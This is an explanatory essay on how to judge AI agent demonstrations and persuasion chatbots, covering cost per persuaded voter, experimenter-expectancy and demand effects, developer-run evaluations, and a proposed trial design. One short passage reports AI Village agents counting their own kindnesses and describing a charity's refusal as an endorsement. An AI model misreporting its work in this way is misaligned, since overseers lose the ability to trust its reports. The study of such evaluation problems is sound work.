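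In the British sample, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot. The pattern was weaker in the United States and could have been due to chance. Jessica Alter, of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, similarly told CBS News that some voters who don't want an organiser at the door may be happy to chat with a machine.

The researchers found no sign that the penalty for using AI was larger when a campaign tried to persuade people, as they had expected. In the United Kingdom, several of the penalties were larger when the campaign only offered information. People still rated openly persuasive AI the worst overall, but an organisation may also be penalised for using a chatbot that offers neutral advice.

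The participants had agreed to fill in a survey and were reacting to a description. Their average willingness, near the middle of the scale, is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 per cent who talked to Parsi's agent, which suggests that stated willingness predicts behaviour poorly. The campaign also always opposed the participant on an issue they cared about, and a message from an ally might have caused less offence.

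Even so, using a chatbot could annoy many more of the people who don't reply without changing the number of conversations a campaign gets.

### The price of getting someone to talk

The estimates that Felix Simon cited for the cost of persuading a voter cover both receiving a message and accepting it. They come from one simple calculation:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

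Chen and colleagues estimated the numerator of this fraction for chatbots by recruiting people in three ways. For the denominator, they assumed that each conversation had the lasting effect they had found on a paid panel, about 5 percentage points.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta, $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
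| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Computing accounted for only about five cents of the cost of each conversation.

The estimate for traditional methods was $100, based on an unskippable YouTube video advertisement. On the panel, human persuasion by video had also produced a lasting effect of about 5 points, but those participants had to watch and were told to pay attention. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent.

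They used the lowest answer, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident. That left 0.05 points per viewing. At five cents per viewing, this gives

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

With the median answer, the effect would be 0.7 points and the cost about $7. The advertisement would be cheaper than all three chatbot methods if it kept just over 2 per cent of its effect. In Google's data, a viewing also costs far less than five cents, which would make the advertisement even cheaper.

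This calculation assumed that the chatbot kept 100 per cent of its effect. The researchers acknowledge that this may overstate the effect, and their comparison of transcripts suggested that it did. Panel members seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had come through the Meta advertisements. If conversations with the Meta group had half the effect, the cost of achieving the same effect with them would double to between about $106 and $147. The claim that chatbots are cheaper is therefore fragile, even without considering how many people they can reach.

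Getting people to use the chatbot was the bigger difficulty. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers think a university's advertisement may have done better than a campaign's would. Multiplying the 0.9 per cent rate by the assumed 5-point effect gives an average of about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advertisement, close to the 0.05 points the researchers assumed for the video.

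The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the study, as Hedrih reported in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026). Hedrih adds that participants may have trusted the chatbot more than they would trust a campaign's because it was part of a scientific study.

The experiments used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Kalla's later work found that newer models can be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Better models would lower the cost per persuaded voter by increasing the effect of each conversation, but they wouldn't by themselves make more people click on an advertisement.

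The rates from these cases have different denominators and count different outcomes, so a higher number doesn't mean a better agent.

| Sender | Recipients | Prior tie to the sender | Identified as AI? | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, through Cornell researchers | US state legislators | None, but the letters looked like voters' mail | No | Reply | 15.4% of emails (17.3% for human letters) |
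| Sales chatbot | Customers of a financial company | Existing customers | Varied at random | Purchase | About 80% lower when identified at the start |
| Vector Political's agents | US voters | Unknown | Unclear | Conversation | About 1.2 per 100 texts |
| Parsi's campaign | Voters | Unknown | Yes | Conversation | About 1.7 per 100 texts |
| Givzey's fundraiser | 45 William & Mary donors | Past donors | Yes | Engagement or gift | About 9% of donors |
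| Chen and colleagues' chatbot | Meta users offered $1 | None known | Yes | At least two messages | 0.9% of people who saw the advertisement |
| Vote.org, ordinary texts | US voters | Unknown | No AI involved | Voting | 0.25 points above people who got no text |

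## Insider and independent trials in psychology, education and policy

Anthropic's vending machine is one of the few AI agents to have served both insiders and outsiders, but the two trials also differed in other ways. Psychologists, education researchers and economists have made cleaner comparisons for decades. Some varied what experimenters expected to find. Others collected a hundred or more trials and compared those run by a programme's developers, or in the first places to adopt it, with the rest.

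### Rats, photographs and schoolchildren

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, tested whether experimenters can get the results they expect without meaning to, by giving psychology students false information about ordinary laboratory rats. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, describe 12 students who each had to teach five rats of the same strain to run a maze. Six students were told that their rats came from a line of good maze-runners, and the other six that theirs would be bad at mazes for genetic reasons.

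The supposedly bright rats did better from the start, while some of the supposedly dull ones wouldn't leave the starting position. Students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more often and more gently, so the false story may have changed how the rats learned as well as how the students saw them. Rosenthal (1963) reports in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* that the cheating he knew of mostly reduced the difference, so it doesn't explain the result. Students had prodded their "dull" rats or made up data for them. When he told one class the truth, the students with "dull" rats admired how he had fooled the others but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

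The evidence from the rats is thin. Rosenthal gives p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 for two such studies, so chance alone would produce differences this large once or twice in 100 attempts. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, calls the differences small and only just significant. The story told about the rats also varied by student, not by rat, so a couple of gifted handlers in one group of six could have produced much of the difference.

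Rosenthal got more striking results with people. In three experiments, 30 experimenters showed about 375 participants photographs of neutral faces and asked them to rate how successful the person in each photograph had recently been, from −10 to +10. Half of the experimenters expected an average of about +5 and half expected −5, but they all read the same instructions. In every experiment, each experimenter who expected +5 got a higher average than any who expected −5.

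Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, objected that these weren't really experiments, because each experimenter had only one kind of photograph. An experiment measures the difference between two conditions, and an expectation that raises every rating doesn't affect that difference. Chow had 20 students show 146 participants a mixture of smiling and sad faces. He told each student that earlier researchers had found an average rating of +5, 0 or −5. The gap between the ratings of smiling and sad faces was 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 points in the three groups, differences that could easily be due to chance. The students' expectations didn't significantly change the overall level of the ratings either.

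This failure to find Rosenthal's effect is only weak evidence against it. Chow's students expected a particular average, not a particular gap, so they had no reason to widen the gap. A smiling face is also less ambiguous than a neutral one. Chow's distinction between a level and a difference is still useful, because most agent demonstrations have nothing to compare their result with, so anything the organisers' hopes add to the number of guests or the sum raised stays in the total.

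Rosenthal and Jacobson tested the idea in a school near San Francisco. In 1964 they told teachers that a new Harvard test could identify children who were about to make rapid progress, and gave them the names of about a fifth of the pupils. The test was an ordinary intelligence test, and the names had been picked at random. By the end of the school year the chosen children had gained more on the test than the others, with the largest gains in the first and second grades. Teachers also described them as happier and more curious. Among the other children, teachers gave worse ratings to those who gained more.

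The teachers didn't seem to have spent extra time with the chosen children, so Rosenthal and Jacobson suspected that the teachers' tone of voice, facial expression and posture had made the difference. In 1984 the statistician Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 such experiments and found that the effect was mostly confined to teachers who had known their pupils for two weeks or less when they received the false information. Teachers who already knew the children apparently trusted their own impressions.

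### An expectation and a stopwatch

Priming means exposing people to an idea in order to change their later behaviour without their noticing. In a 1996 study, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that people who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked away more slowly. In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the study in Brussels with 120 students, twice as many as in the two original experiments combined. Hidden infrared sensors timed the students along 9.75 metres of corridor, and the experimenters didn't know who had received which words. Students who had read words about old age took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, which is no real difference.

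The researchers then recruited 10 new experimenters and 50 new participants. In an hour-long briefing, they persuaded half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed them up. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as that experimenter expected. This time the experimenters could tell who had received the old-age words. They also timed everyone with a stopwatch, because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable.

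| What the experimenter expected | How the time was measured | After old-age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 seconds | 6.52 seconds |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 seconds | 6.73 seconds |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 seconds | 6.01 seconds |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 seconds | 6.43 seconds |

When experimenters expected people to walk more slowly after the old-age words, the sensors showed that they did. The experimenters' expectations couldn't bias the sensors, so the experimenters must have treated the two groups differently in some way, despite following a strict script. When experimenters expected people to walk faster, they recorded a difference of 0.63 seconds by stopwatch that the sensors didn't detect, so their expectations had affected their timing but not how people walked.

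Doyen and colleagues conclude that both the words and the expectation contributed. But the words may have contributed very little, since they had no effect on walking in the first experiment. There were also only five experimenters on each side, so one with an unusually brisk or sleepy manner could have influenced the averages. The contrast between stopwatch and sensors is more reliable, because both timed the same people on the same walk.

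### A hint and a favour

Rosenthal concentrated on the experimenter, and the psychiatrist Martin Orne on the participants. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that participants try to work out what a study is for and then help it succeed. He called the cues that reveal a study's purpose "demand characteristics", which include the instructions, the setting and any rumours about the research.

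He based this partly on how much people will do once they have agreed to be in an experiment. When he asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they were astonished and asked why. People who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment were told to do the same, and they asked where they should do them. He also tried to find a task so pointless that people would refuse it. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions and left the room, but they kept going for hours. They carried on even when he told them to tear up each finished sheet.

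Orne showed that participants are willing to oblige experimenters, but not how much this changes a typical result. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) measured that in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or working for pay. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If these open hints are stronger than any clue in an ordinary study, then behaviour unaffected by either should lie between that of the two groups.

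The groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, enough to move the middle person in a line of 100 past about five others. The gap ranged from almost nothing for unpaid work to 0.29 for deciding how much money to return to a stranger who had entrusted it to them.

A direct request had a much larger effect. The researchers told some participants "You will do us a favor" if they did more than usual, and told others the same about doing less. The two groups differed by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move a person past about 23 people in the same line. In the work task, participants valued pleasing the researchers as much as a 20 per cent rise in pay.

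Political scientists found even less response to hints. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. According to de Quidt and colleagues, some participants in an early version of one study heard that job applicants with white-sounding names were expected to get more interviews because of historical advantages. Others heard that applicants with African American names were expected to get more because companies want more diverse staff. These predictions made little difference to participants' answers, and even paying participants to answer as the researchers hoped didn't consistently change them.

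One reason could be that participants weren't reading carefully. Gaurav Sood, a political scientist, raised this possibility in a statistics blog post, *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). People who skim the instructions can't act on a hint in them. Small demand effects would then be less reassuring than they look. The same inattention would weaken a study's real effects, and attentive people in another setting might respond more to hints.

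A later study makes inattention a less convincing explanation. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 2,254 people, on sharing money, judging a moral dilemma and attitudes to social groups. Participants who were told the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study's purpose, so enough of them must have read it, but their behaviour stayed the same. They understood what the researchers expected but apparently didn't care about meeting that expectation.

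*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, with a likely range of 0.12 to 0.31. Individual effects varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one study. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tested the worst case, in which a dishonest researcher pushes two groups in opposite directions. This never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but in the larger online samples it sometimes produced a difference where none existed. A 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that these effects probably have limited impact and that good study design usually deals with them.

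### Why the laboratory and the web disagree

These results can all be right, because expectations could influence participants in different ways in each experiment. In Brussels, the experimenter was in the room, knew which words each person had seen and held the stopwatch. An online participant reads a sentence from a stranger, and software records the answer. People can also pick up an experimenter's mood without guessing the hypothesis. Most of the students in the first Brussels experiment saw no link between the words and their walking, but a person can slow down to match a slow experimenter without noticing such a link.

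Sample size also matters, because a study with 10 experimenters can detect only a large effect. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will therefore exaggerate the effect. An experiment with thousands of people can reach significance without a chance overestimate. Rosenthal's and Doyen's work is therefore good evidence that expectations can change results, but a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

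In a comparison of two groups, demand changes the result only if it is stronger in one of them:

measured effect = true effect + (demand in the treatment group − demand in the control group)

If both groups give £2 extra to please the researcher, the £2 cancels out.

### School programmes judged by their developers

Insiders can influence a trial through expectations, but they also choose the place, the measure and the amount of support, and may decide whether anyone hears about the outcome. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, estimated the combined effect of these advantages in education. They used about 170 studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of school programme evaluations checked against quality standards.

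Programmes raised pupils' results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average in studies their developers had carried out or paid for, and by a little under 0.2 in the rest. These were respectable studies with comparison groups, so a sound design evidently doesn't remove the whole difference.

Wolf and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that developers have better programmes. Several other explanations are plausible. A developer may choose a test that closely matches what the programme teaches, or send staff to help whenever a teacher gets stuck. Enthusiastic schools may volunteer, and a company has little reason to publicise a disappointing result. The comparison can't separate these causes. Some of them also make the programme work better for the pupils in the trial, but it would be a mistake to expect the same results from a school that won't get the help.

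### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, meant to get more people to do something without forcing them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test such changes for government agencies. The government trials covered 23 million people, and the researchers obtained every trial the two units had run.

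| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in people taking the action | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

They attribute about 70 per cent of this gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the remainder came from differences in the nudges themselves, such as their subject and technique.

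An invented trial illustrates how selection can have such a large effect. Suppose that 20 per cent of people normally fill in a form, and a researcher tests a new letter with 250 people in each group. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. An estimate has to be at least that large before it counts as statistically significant. If the letter really adds 1.4 points, most such trials will find nothing significant, and the few that do will report five times the true effect or more. A journal that printed only those few would fill up with honest trials and a badly wrong average.

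The nudge units weren't independent either, since they helped design the nudges they tested. Their lower figure comes mainly from large samples and from counting the failures, not from having outsiders run the trials. Being an insider is therefore less of a problem when every result is available, although the education figures suggest it can still be one.

### The first ten places

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million households. The company Opower worked with electricity and gas suppliers to send households letters that compared their energy use with that of their neighbours. The early trials were large and accurate, but when Allcott used detailed records from the first 10 sites to predict the savings at the next 101, the predictions were substantially too high.

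The households hadn't asked for the letters, so they count as uninvolved here. The selection happened among the suppliers. Suppliers in areas with more environmentalists were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Suppliers also started with households that used a lot of energy and could easily cut back, then extended the programme to households with less to save.

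All ten successful repeats took place in the kind of area that was keen to go first, so more repeats there would only have given a more precise answer about keen areas. Allcott had adjusted for many measurable differences between households, but this didn't solve the problem.

### When an unrepresentative sample is good enough

*Practical Considerations*, a chapter in a research methods textbook, describes research volunteers as better educated, more sociable and more in need of approval than people who don't volunteer. It warns that a rational argument might therefore persuade volunteers more easily than it would the general population.

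In *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) tested how much such differences matter. They matched each of 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples with a repeat on a convenience sample, made up of people who are easy to recruit. The pairs contained 101,745 responses in total.

Earlier work had found that the average effects in such pairs usually agree. This could be because nearly everyone responds in much the same way, or because people respond very differently but for reasons unrelated to who ends up in the convenience sample. To test these explanations, Coppock and colleagues compared the effects within smaller groups of participants. With some exceptions, the effects were similar across groups, which supports the first explanation. If a text has the same effect on graduates and school-leavers,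 a sample with too many graduates still gives the right average effect.

This is the best argument for taking the AI persuasion experiments on paid panels seriously, and it is strong for comparisons between people who read the same text. But the people in the national samples had also agreed to answer a survey, so the study compares two groups of recruited strangers.

It doesn't contradict Allcott either. How much energy a household can save depends on how much it uses, and the suppliers chose their first customers partly on that basis. Answers to a survey question have no obvious limit of this kind. An unrepresentative sample is harmless when the trait that makes it unrepresentative doesn't affect the response. In the petition experiments, though, the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, so an audience of supporters is unrepresentative in a way that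 does affect the response.

### What could affect an agent demonstration

Early audiences for AI agents resemble Opower's first suppliers. The Village's donors were people who followed it, and Andon Labs opened its shop in San Francisco, where an AI manager is a reason to visit. This type of selection is plausible even when the customers have no tie to anyone involved, and it doesn't necessarily favour the agent. Anthropic's employees were keen to go first, but many of them wanted to trick the shop into giving them a tungsten cube.

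Rosenthal's work with rats suggests that operators' expectations can influence the agent itself. An operator who believes that a new model is capable may explain a problem more patiently or give it another day before stepping in. A hopeful suggestion such as "have you tried a park?" will help a language model more than gentle handling helped the rats, although the model can't feel how gently it is treated. Raudenbush's finding suggests that operators' expectations matter most for a new model, before they have watched it work.

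A problem similar to the stopwatch one arose in the Village, where the agents counted their own acts of kindness and reported a charity's refusal as an endorsement. Such self-reporting can make results wrong even if nobody influences the recipients.

Demand effects are harder to judge. A stranger who gets an unexpected email doesn't know about the experiment, so can't try to help it. A guest who knows the host, likes the project and is on camera is probably more like someone the researchers have asked for a favour than like an online worker who reads a hint. But people can also resist. When Rosenthal gave experimenters extra rewards or plain instructions to get a particular result, they tended to get the opposite, and he suspected that they felt bribed.

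Developers of AI agents have most of the same advantages as developers of school programmes. They set the goal, choose what counts as success, supply help and decide when to stop. AI Digest limits one of these advantages by keeping a page for each goal, including the failed ones, much as the nudge units kept a record of every trial. Most other stories about agents reach the public because someone found them remarkable. Journals favour nudges that worked, but newspapers readily report dramatic failures, so the published record of AI agents probably contains too many striking successes and failures and too few uneventful attempts, such as those in which nobody replied.

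## How to test an AI agent on people with no tie to it

Testers have to decide what they will count before the agent sends anything, so that they include the attempts nobody answers. Suppose a town council wants to know whether an agent could bring residents to a tree-planting day. A large turnout of the developers' friends would not show that, and neither would a hundred warm replies from a mailing list of AI enthusiasts.

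### Before the first message

The design starts with the claim to be tested, because everything else depends on it. A claim about the public needs a population and a number, for example that at least 1 per cent of the town's adults will sign up if the agent emails them.

The testers should then draw names at random from a list that the builders did not choose. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, give registered voters and physicians as examples of groups for which such lists exist. A newsletter's subscriber list is less suitable because subscribers have already shown an interest. In a small town, a random draw might still include a relative of one of the builders. The testers can check for this beforehand by comparing the names with the builders' contacts, since asking the recipients would warn them that something was coming.

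Giving the agent a list lets it skip the search for working addresses, and the Village's agents failed at that search most of the time. To test the claim that an agent can do the whole job, the testers should describe the population, let the agent find people in it, and check afterwards whom it tried to reach.

A team with no stake in the agent should run the trial. The builders can have a week to fix their software on a practice list, which addresses Kokotajlo's worry about poor tools, but they shouldn't change it after that. The outside team may have hopes of its own, as the Wall Street Journal's reporters did, so its pay shouldn't depend on the result.

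The team should also publicly register its plans in advance, including the agent's instructions. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes a well-known study in which a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories wrote 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions. Researchers can't script such conversations, and a small change in that paragraph could change all of them. Wardle, Brown and Scales want researchers to publish the exact prompt and model version, and to register how they will analyse the transcripts as well as the main outcome.

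During the trial, someone has to log every human intervention, including restarts of a frozen computer and any messages that a reviewer blocked. Each entry should record the time, who intervened, what they did and whether the agent had asked for it.

The agent also needs a fixed limit on messages, such as one email and one reminder to each of 5,000 people within ten days. Otherwise an agent could look more persuasive just because it sent more messages, and, as with the campaign texts, nobody could tell whether a rate was per message or per person. A fixed end date stops the organisers from ending the trial when the results look good.

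Finally, the count includes everyone on the list. Suppose that 4,600 of the 5,000 emails arrive, 60 people reply, 25 sign up and 9 come to the park. Those nine are 15 per cent of the people who replied but 0.18 per cent of the people the agent was meant to reach. A reader needs all five numbers to understand how both percentages can be correct.

### Ties crossed with help

A crossed design varies the audience's ties to the agent separately from the human help the agent gets. Connected and uninvolved people both get messages from an agent working alone and from an agent with a helper. One more group hears from a human, and another hears from nobody. The sign-up rates below are invented.

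| | Agent alone | Agent with a helper | Human sender | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected people | 12% | 20% | 22% | 4% |
| Uninvolved people | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |

A demonstration would have produced the 20 per cent rate, which is 20 times too high as a forecast of what the agent could do alone with the public. The table shows two reasons for the gap. With a helper present, the rate drops from 20 per cent among connected people to 2 per cent among uninvolved people, and removing the helper halves that to 1 per cent.

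The group that hears from nobody shows how many people would have signed up anyway. Four per cent of the connected people in that group did, perhaps because a friend mentioned the event, so the unaided agent added 8 percentage points in that row rather than 12. Comparing the agent with the human sender shows how much of a poor result is due to the request. If a person with the same list and message budget also gets only 2 per cent to sign up, most of the town doesn't want to plant trees.

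Whether a helper matters more among connected people than among uninvolved people depends on the measure. The absolute increase was larger among connected people, at 8 points compared with 1 point. The relative increase was larger among uninvolved people, whose rate doubled, while the rate among connected people rose by two-thirds. A team should choose its measure before seeing the results, because otherwise it could support either conclusion.

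A computer can randomly assign the helper and the sender, but not whether someone is a friend of the developers. People in the two rows may therefore differ in age, income or distance from the park as well as in their ties. Drawing some of the uninvolved people from the same neighbourhoods and occupations as the connected ones would reduce these differences. Adding a group of people who like AI but have never heard of the project would help separate the effect of a tie from the effect of an interest in AI.

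The helper needs rules too. One workable rule is that the helper answers the agent's questions for up to 30 minutes a day but never volunteers an idea. Looser rules would be closer to the Village's open chat but would make the test harder to repeat.

None of the trials discussed made this full comparison. The Village's two fundraisers differed in the amount of help, Anthropic's shop had customers with different ties, and Kreps and Kriner compared AI letters with human ones. Combining these results would not fill in the table, because the trials used different agents and requests and took place in different years.

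### How many people it takes

Researchers commonly plan a trial so that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which they call its power. They also accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, counting errors in either direction. For two reply rates, p₁ and p₂, these conventions give

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell a rate of 1 per cent from a rate of 2 per cent, the sum is

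7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

So each group needs about 2,300 people, which would produce about 23 replies in one group and 46 in the other. Detecting a difference between 12 per cent and 20 per cent, as in the table's first row, takes only about 330 people per group, but even that would be difficult for a small project. Four such groups would need about 1,300 connected people, and the Village's Twitter account had a little over 400 followers at the end of its first event.

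Small trials are especially misleading when nothing happens. Suppose an agent gets no replies to 30 delivered emails. If one person in ten would normally answer, the chance of such a silence is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

which is unlikely but possible. Thirty unanswered emails therefore rule out only reply rates above about 10 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 3 per cent, close to what ColonistOne reported, would get no reply from 30 people about 40 per cent of the time. It would have to reach about 100 people to have a 95 per cent chance of hearing from even one.

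These sums treat each recipient as independent evidence, which is wrong if the question is about the agent or its helper, because an agent that starts with a poor opening line may send it to everyone. Suppose the agent's true reply rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With ten runs per side, telling a 1 per cent reply rate from a 2 per cent one would take about 3,800 people per side. With three runs per side, no number of emails would be enough, because differences between runs could too easily hide the effect.

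Opinions are harder still. For an average shift measured in standard deviations, the formula is

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ shift²

Take the 1.2 conversations per 100 texts that one campaign firm reported, treat them as 1.2 per cent of people, and suppose that each conversation shifts opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, as Kalla's single open conversation did. The average shift over everyone contacted is

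0.012 × 0.36 ≈ 0.0043

and detecting it would take about 840,000 people per group, all of whom would have to answer a survey. If the testers could look only at the people who engage, they would need

15.7 ÷ 0.36² ≈ 120

people per group. They can't simply compare the people who replied with the people nobody contacted, though, because they don't know who in the second group would have answered.

### A conversation about something else

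Political scientists can find those people with a placebo design. Testers approach everyone the same way, but only half of those who respond get the persuasive conversation, while the others talk about something unrelated. Both groups consist of people who responded, so the testers can leave everyone else out of the follow-up survey.

*Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* discusses the method using voter turnout campaigns as an example. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon used it in a study of attitudes to abortion, in which canvassers talked to the placebo group about recycling. The canvassing had no detectable effect on attitudes to abortion, and the estimate was precise enough to be informative.

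The gain comes from how a low response rate affects the margin of error. Let N be the total number of people in two equal groups, A the share who engage and σ² the variance of opinions. The variance of the estimated effect among those who engage is then

without a placebo: 4σ² ÷ (N × A²)

with a placebo: 4σ² ÷ (N × A)

The placebo design needs only A times as many people for the same precision, where A is the share of people reached. Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who reach 20 per cent of households and change the answers of those they reach by 5 percentage points. Without a placebo, the researchers would need about 80,000 survey responses. With a placebo, canvassers would have to try about 16,000 households, and the researchers would survey only the 3,200 people who came to the door.

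For an agent that engages 1.2 per cent of people, the reduction is a factor of about 83. Getting 120 conversations in each group would take about 10,000 emails per group, or 20,000 altogether, which makes for a large but feasible trial.

The result is unbiased only on three assumptions, which the tree-planting example makes easier to check:

- **The same kinds of people engage in both groups.** An email about trees and an email about library opening hours would attract different people. The agent should send everyone the same opening message, and a computer should choose the topic only after someone replies.
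- **The placebo doesn't affect the outcome.** Recycling was a sensible topic in a study about abortion, but talking about it might make people keener to plant trees. Library hours would be safer.
- **The same kinds of people drop out of both groups.** If residents who dislike the council leave the conversation about trees and then ignore the survey, the people who remain will make the agent look too persuasive.

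Another problem is that the shared opening message has to be vague enough to lead to either subject, such as an invitation to chat about life in the town. An honest email about trees might get more replies or fewer, and from different people. The trial would measure the effect of a conversation only on people who accept a vague invitation.

It also leaves out any annoyance among people who never answer. To measure that, the testers would have to survey some people who got the email and some who didn't. Detecting an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 answers per group. This is far fewer than 840,000, because annoyance could affect nearly everyone on the list, while persuasion reaches only the few who talk.

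### What a survey beforehand gains and loses

Asking people for their opinions before the trial makes the results more precise, because much of the variation between people existed before it began. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston write in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that researchers seldom do this in survey experiments because they fear it will change the results. The paper's title suggests the fear is mostly misplaced.

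In their abortion study, Broockman and colleagues combined several questions into one score, and people's earlier answers predicted 81 per cent of the variation in their later ones. With a single question, the figure was about 25 per cent. In each case, the number of people a trial needs falls by the same percentage, so researchers with a good set of questions can send thousands fewer emails. People who had answered one online survey were also easy to find again, and about 75 per cent answered a second.

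Only about 7 per cent of people accepted the first invitation. If every recipient had to complete a survey beforehand, recruiting 20,000 of them would take nearly 290,000 invitations. With the more precise score, about 73,000 invitations would be enough, even allowing for people who skip the second survey. A test of that size would produce only about 60 conversations in total, so a few odd ones could change the result.

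The bigger drawback is that the 7 per cent who agreed to the survey have shown that they answer unexpected requests from strangers, which is the behaviour a test of cold outreach is supposed to measure. They are less involved than most panel participants, because they agreed to a survey and not to hear from an agent, but they no longer represent the whole list. It would be better to measure an agent's reply rate on people who were not sent the survey, and to keep the survey group for questions about opinion.

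### Acts before answers

For the tree-planting day, the best outcome to measure is how many people turn up, followed by how many sign up. Sign-ups can be misleading, since about one in five people who signed up for the Village's second event attended. A survey question about willingness is a poor substitute for either measure, and it should come after both counts because a survey about trees may remind people of the event.

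The testers should count unwelcome results as carefully as welcome ones, including complaints, spam reports and requests to stop. Wardle and colleagues examined conversations with people whom the conspiracy chatbot had failed to persuade. Some were bored, but others were furious, and one wrote "I can't argue with a computer." The researchers warn that such exchanges might strengthen the original belief or put people off chatbots in general. An average can hide these reactions if enough other people moved in the intended direction.

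The council's most experienced organiser should write the human sender's email, using the same facts and sign-up link as the agent's message. If the agent is compared with a dull paragraph written in five minutes, its success will be weak evidence that the council needs an agent. The chatbot in the HPV trial would have looked like a success if it had not been compared with the existing health material.

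Effects fade, so the testers should schedule at least one follow-up measurement in advance. They could record who waters the trees in July or comes to the next planting day. For opinions, a survey after a month would be a reasonable minimum, because much of GPT-4o's effect on political views had disappeared by then.

The people who classify the replies shouldn't know which group each reply came from. "Sounds lovely, I'll see" could be a yes or a polite refusal, and a hopeful developer will count more such replies as yes. The testers can remove the sender's name and any mention of AI, mix the replies together and give each one to two readers who work separately. Automatic holiday messages need their own category. Attendance is easier to measure, since somebody at the gate can count people without knowing who invited them. The agent can keep its own tally, but the testers shouldn't use it as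 the result.

### Using people's time without asking

If a trial can't answer its question, even a small burden on people who didn't agree to it is hard to justify. *Field Experiments and Behavioral Theories* applies this principle to political science, arguing that the benefits of an uninformative field experiment cannot outweigh its harms. Sending 30 emails to strangers wastes a little of their time if 30 are too few to answer the question, even though sending 20,000 would bother more people.

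The size of the test still matters because each email takes up someone's time. If each person spends 20 seconds on an email, 20,000 emails take about 110 hours and 840,000 take more than 4,600. The placebo design therefore has an ethical advantage as well as a financial one, although it also takes time from the placebo group, whose conversations about library hours are of no use to them.

Researchers don't always need consent in advance. Under the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human participants, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. When appropriate, researchers must give participants further information afterwards. The rule mainly covers federally funded research, so a company that tests its own agent with its own money may not need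 an ethics board's approval, though it could still ask an independent board to review the study.

Researchers can withhold the hypothesis without lying to people. A trial of the tree-planting agent can avoid telling residents that some of them are hearing from a human organiser, but the agent doesn't need to pretend to be a retired gardener. Researchers who don't get each person's consent can still ask permission from someone responsible for the community, as the Zurich researchers could have done on Reddit.

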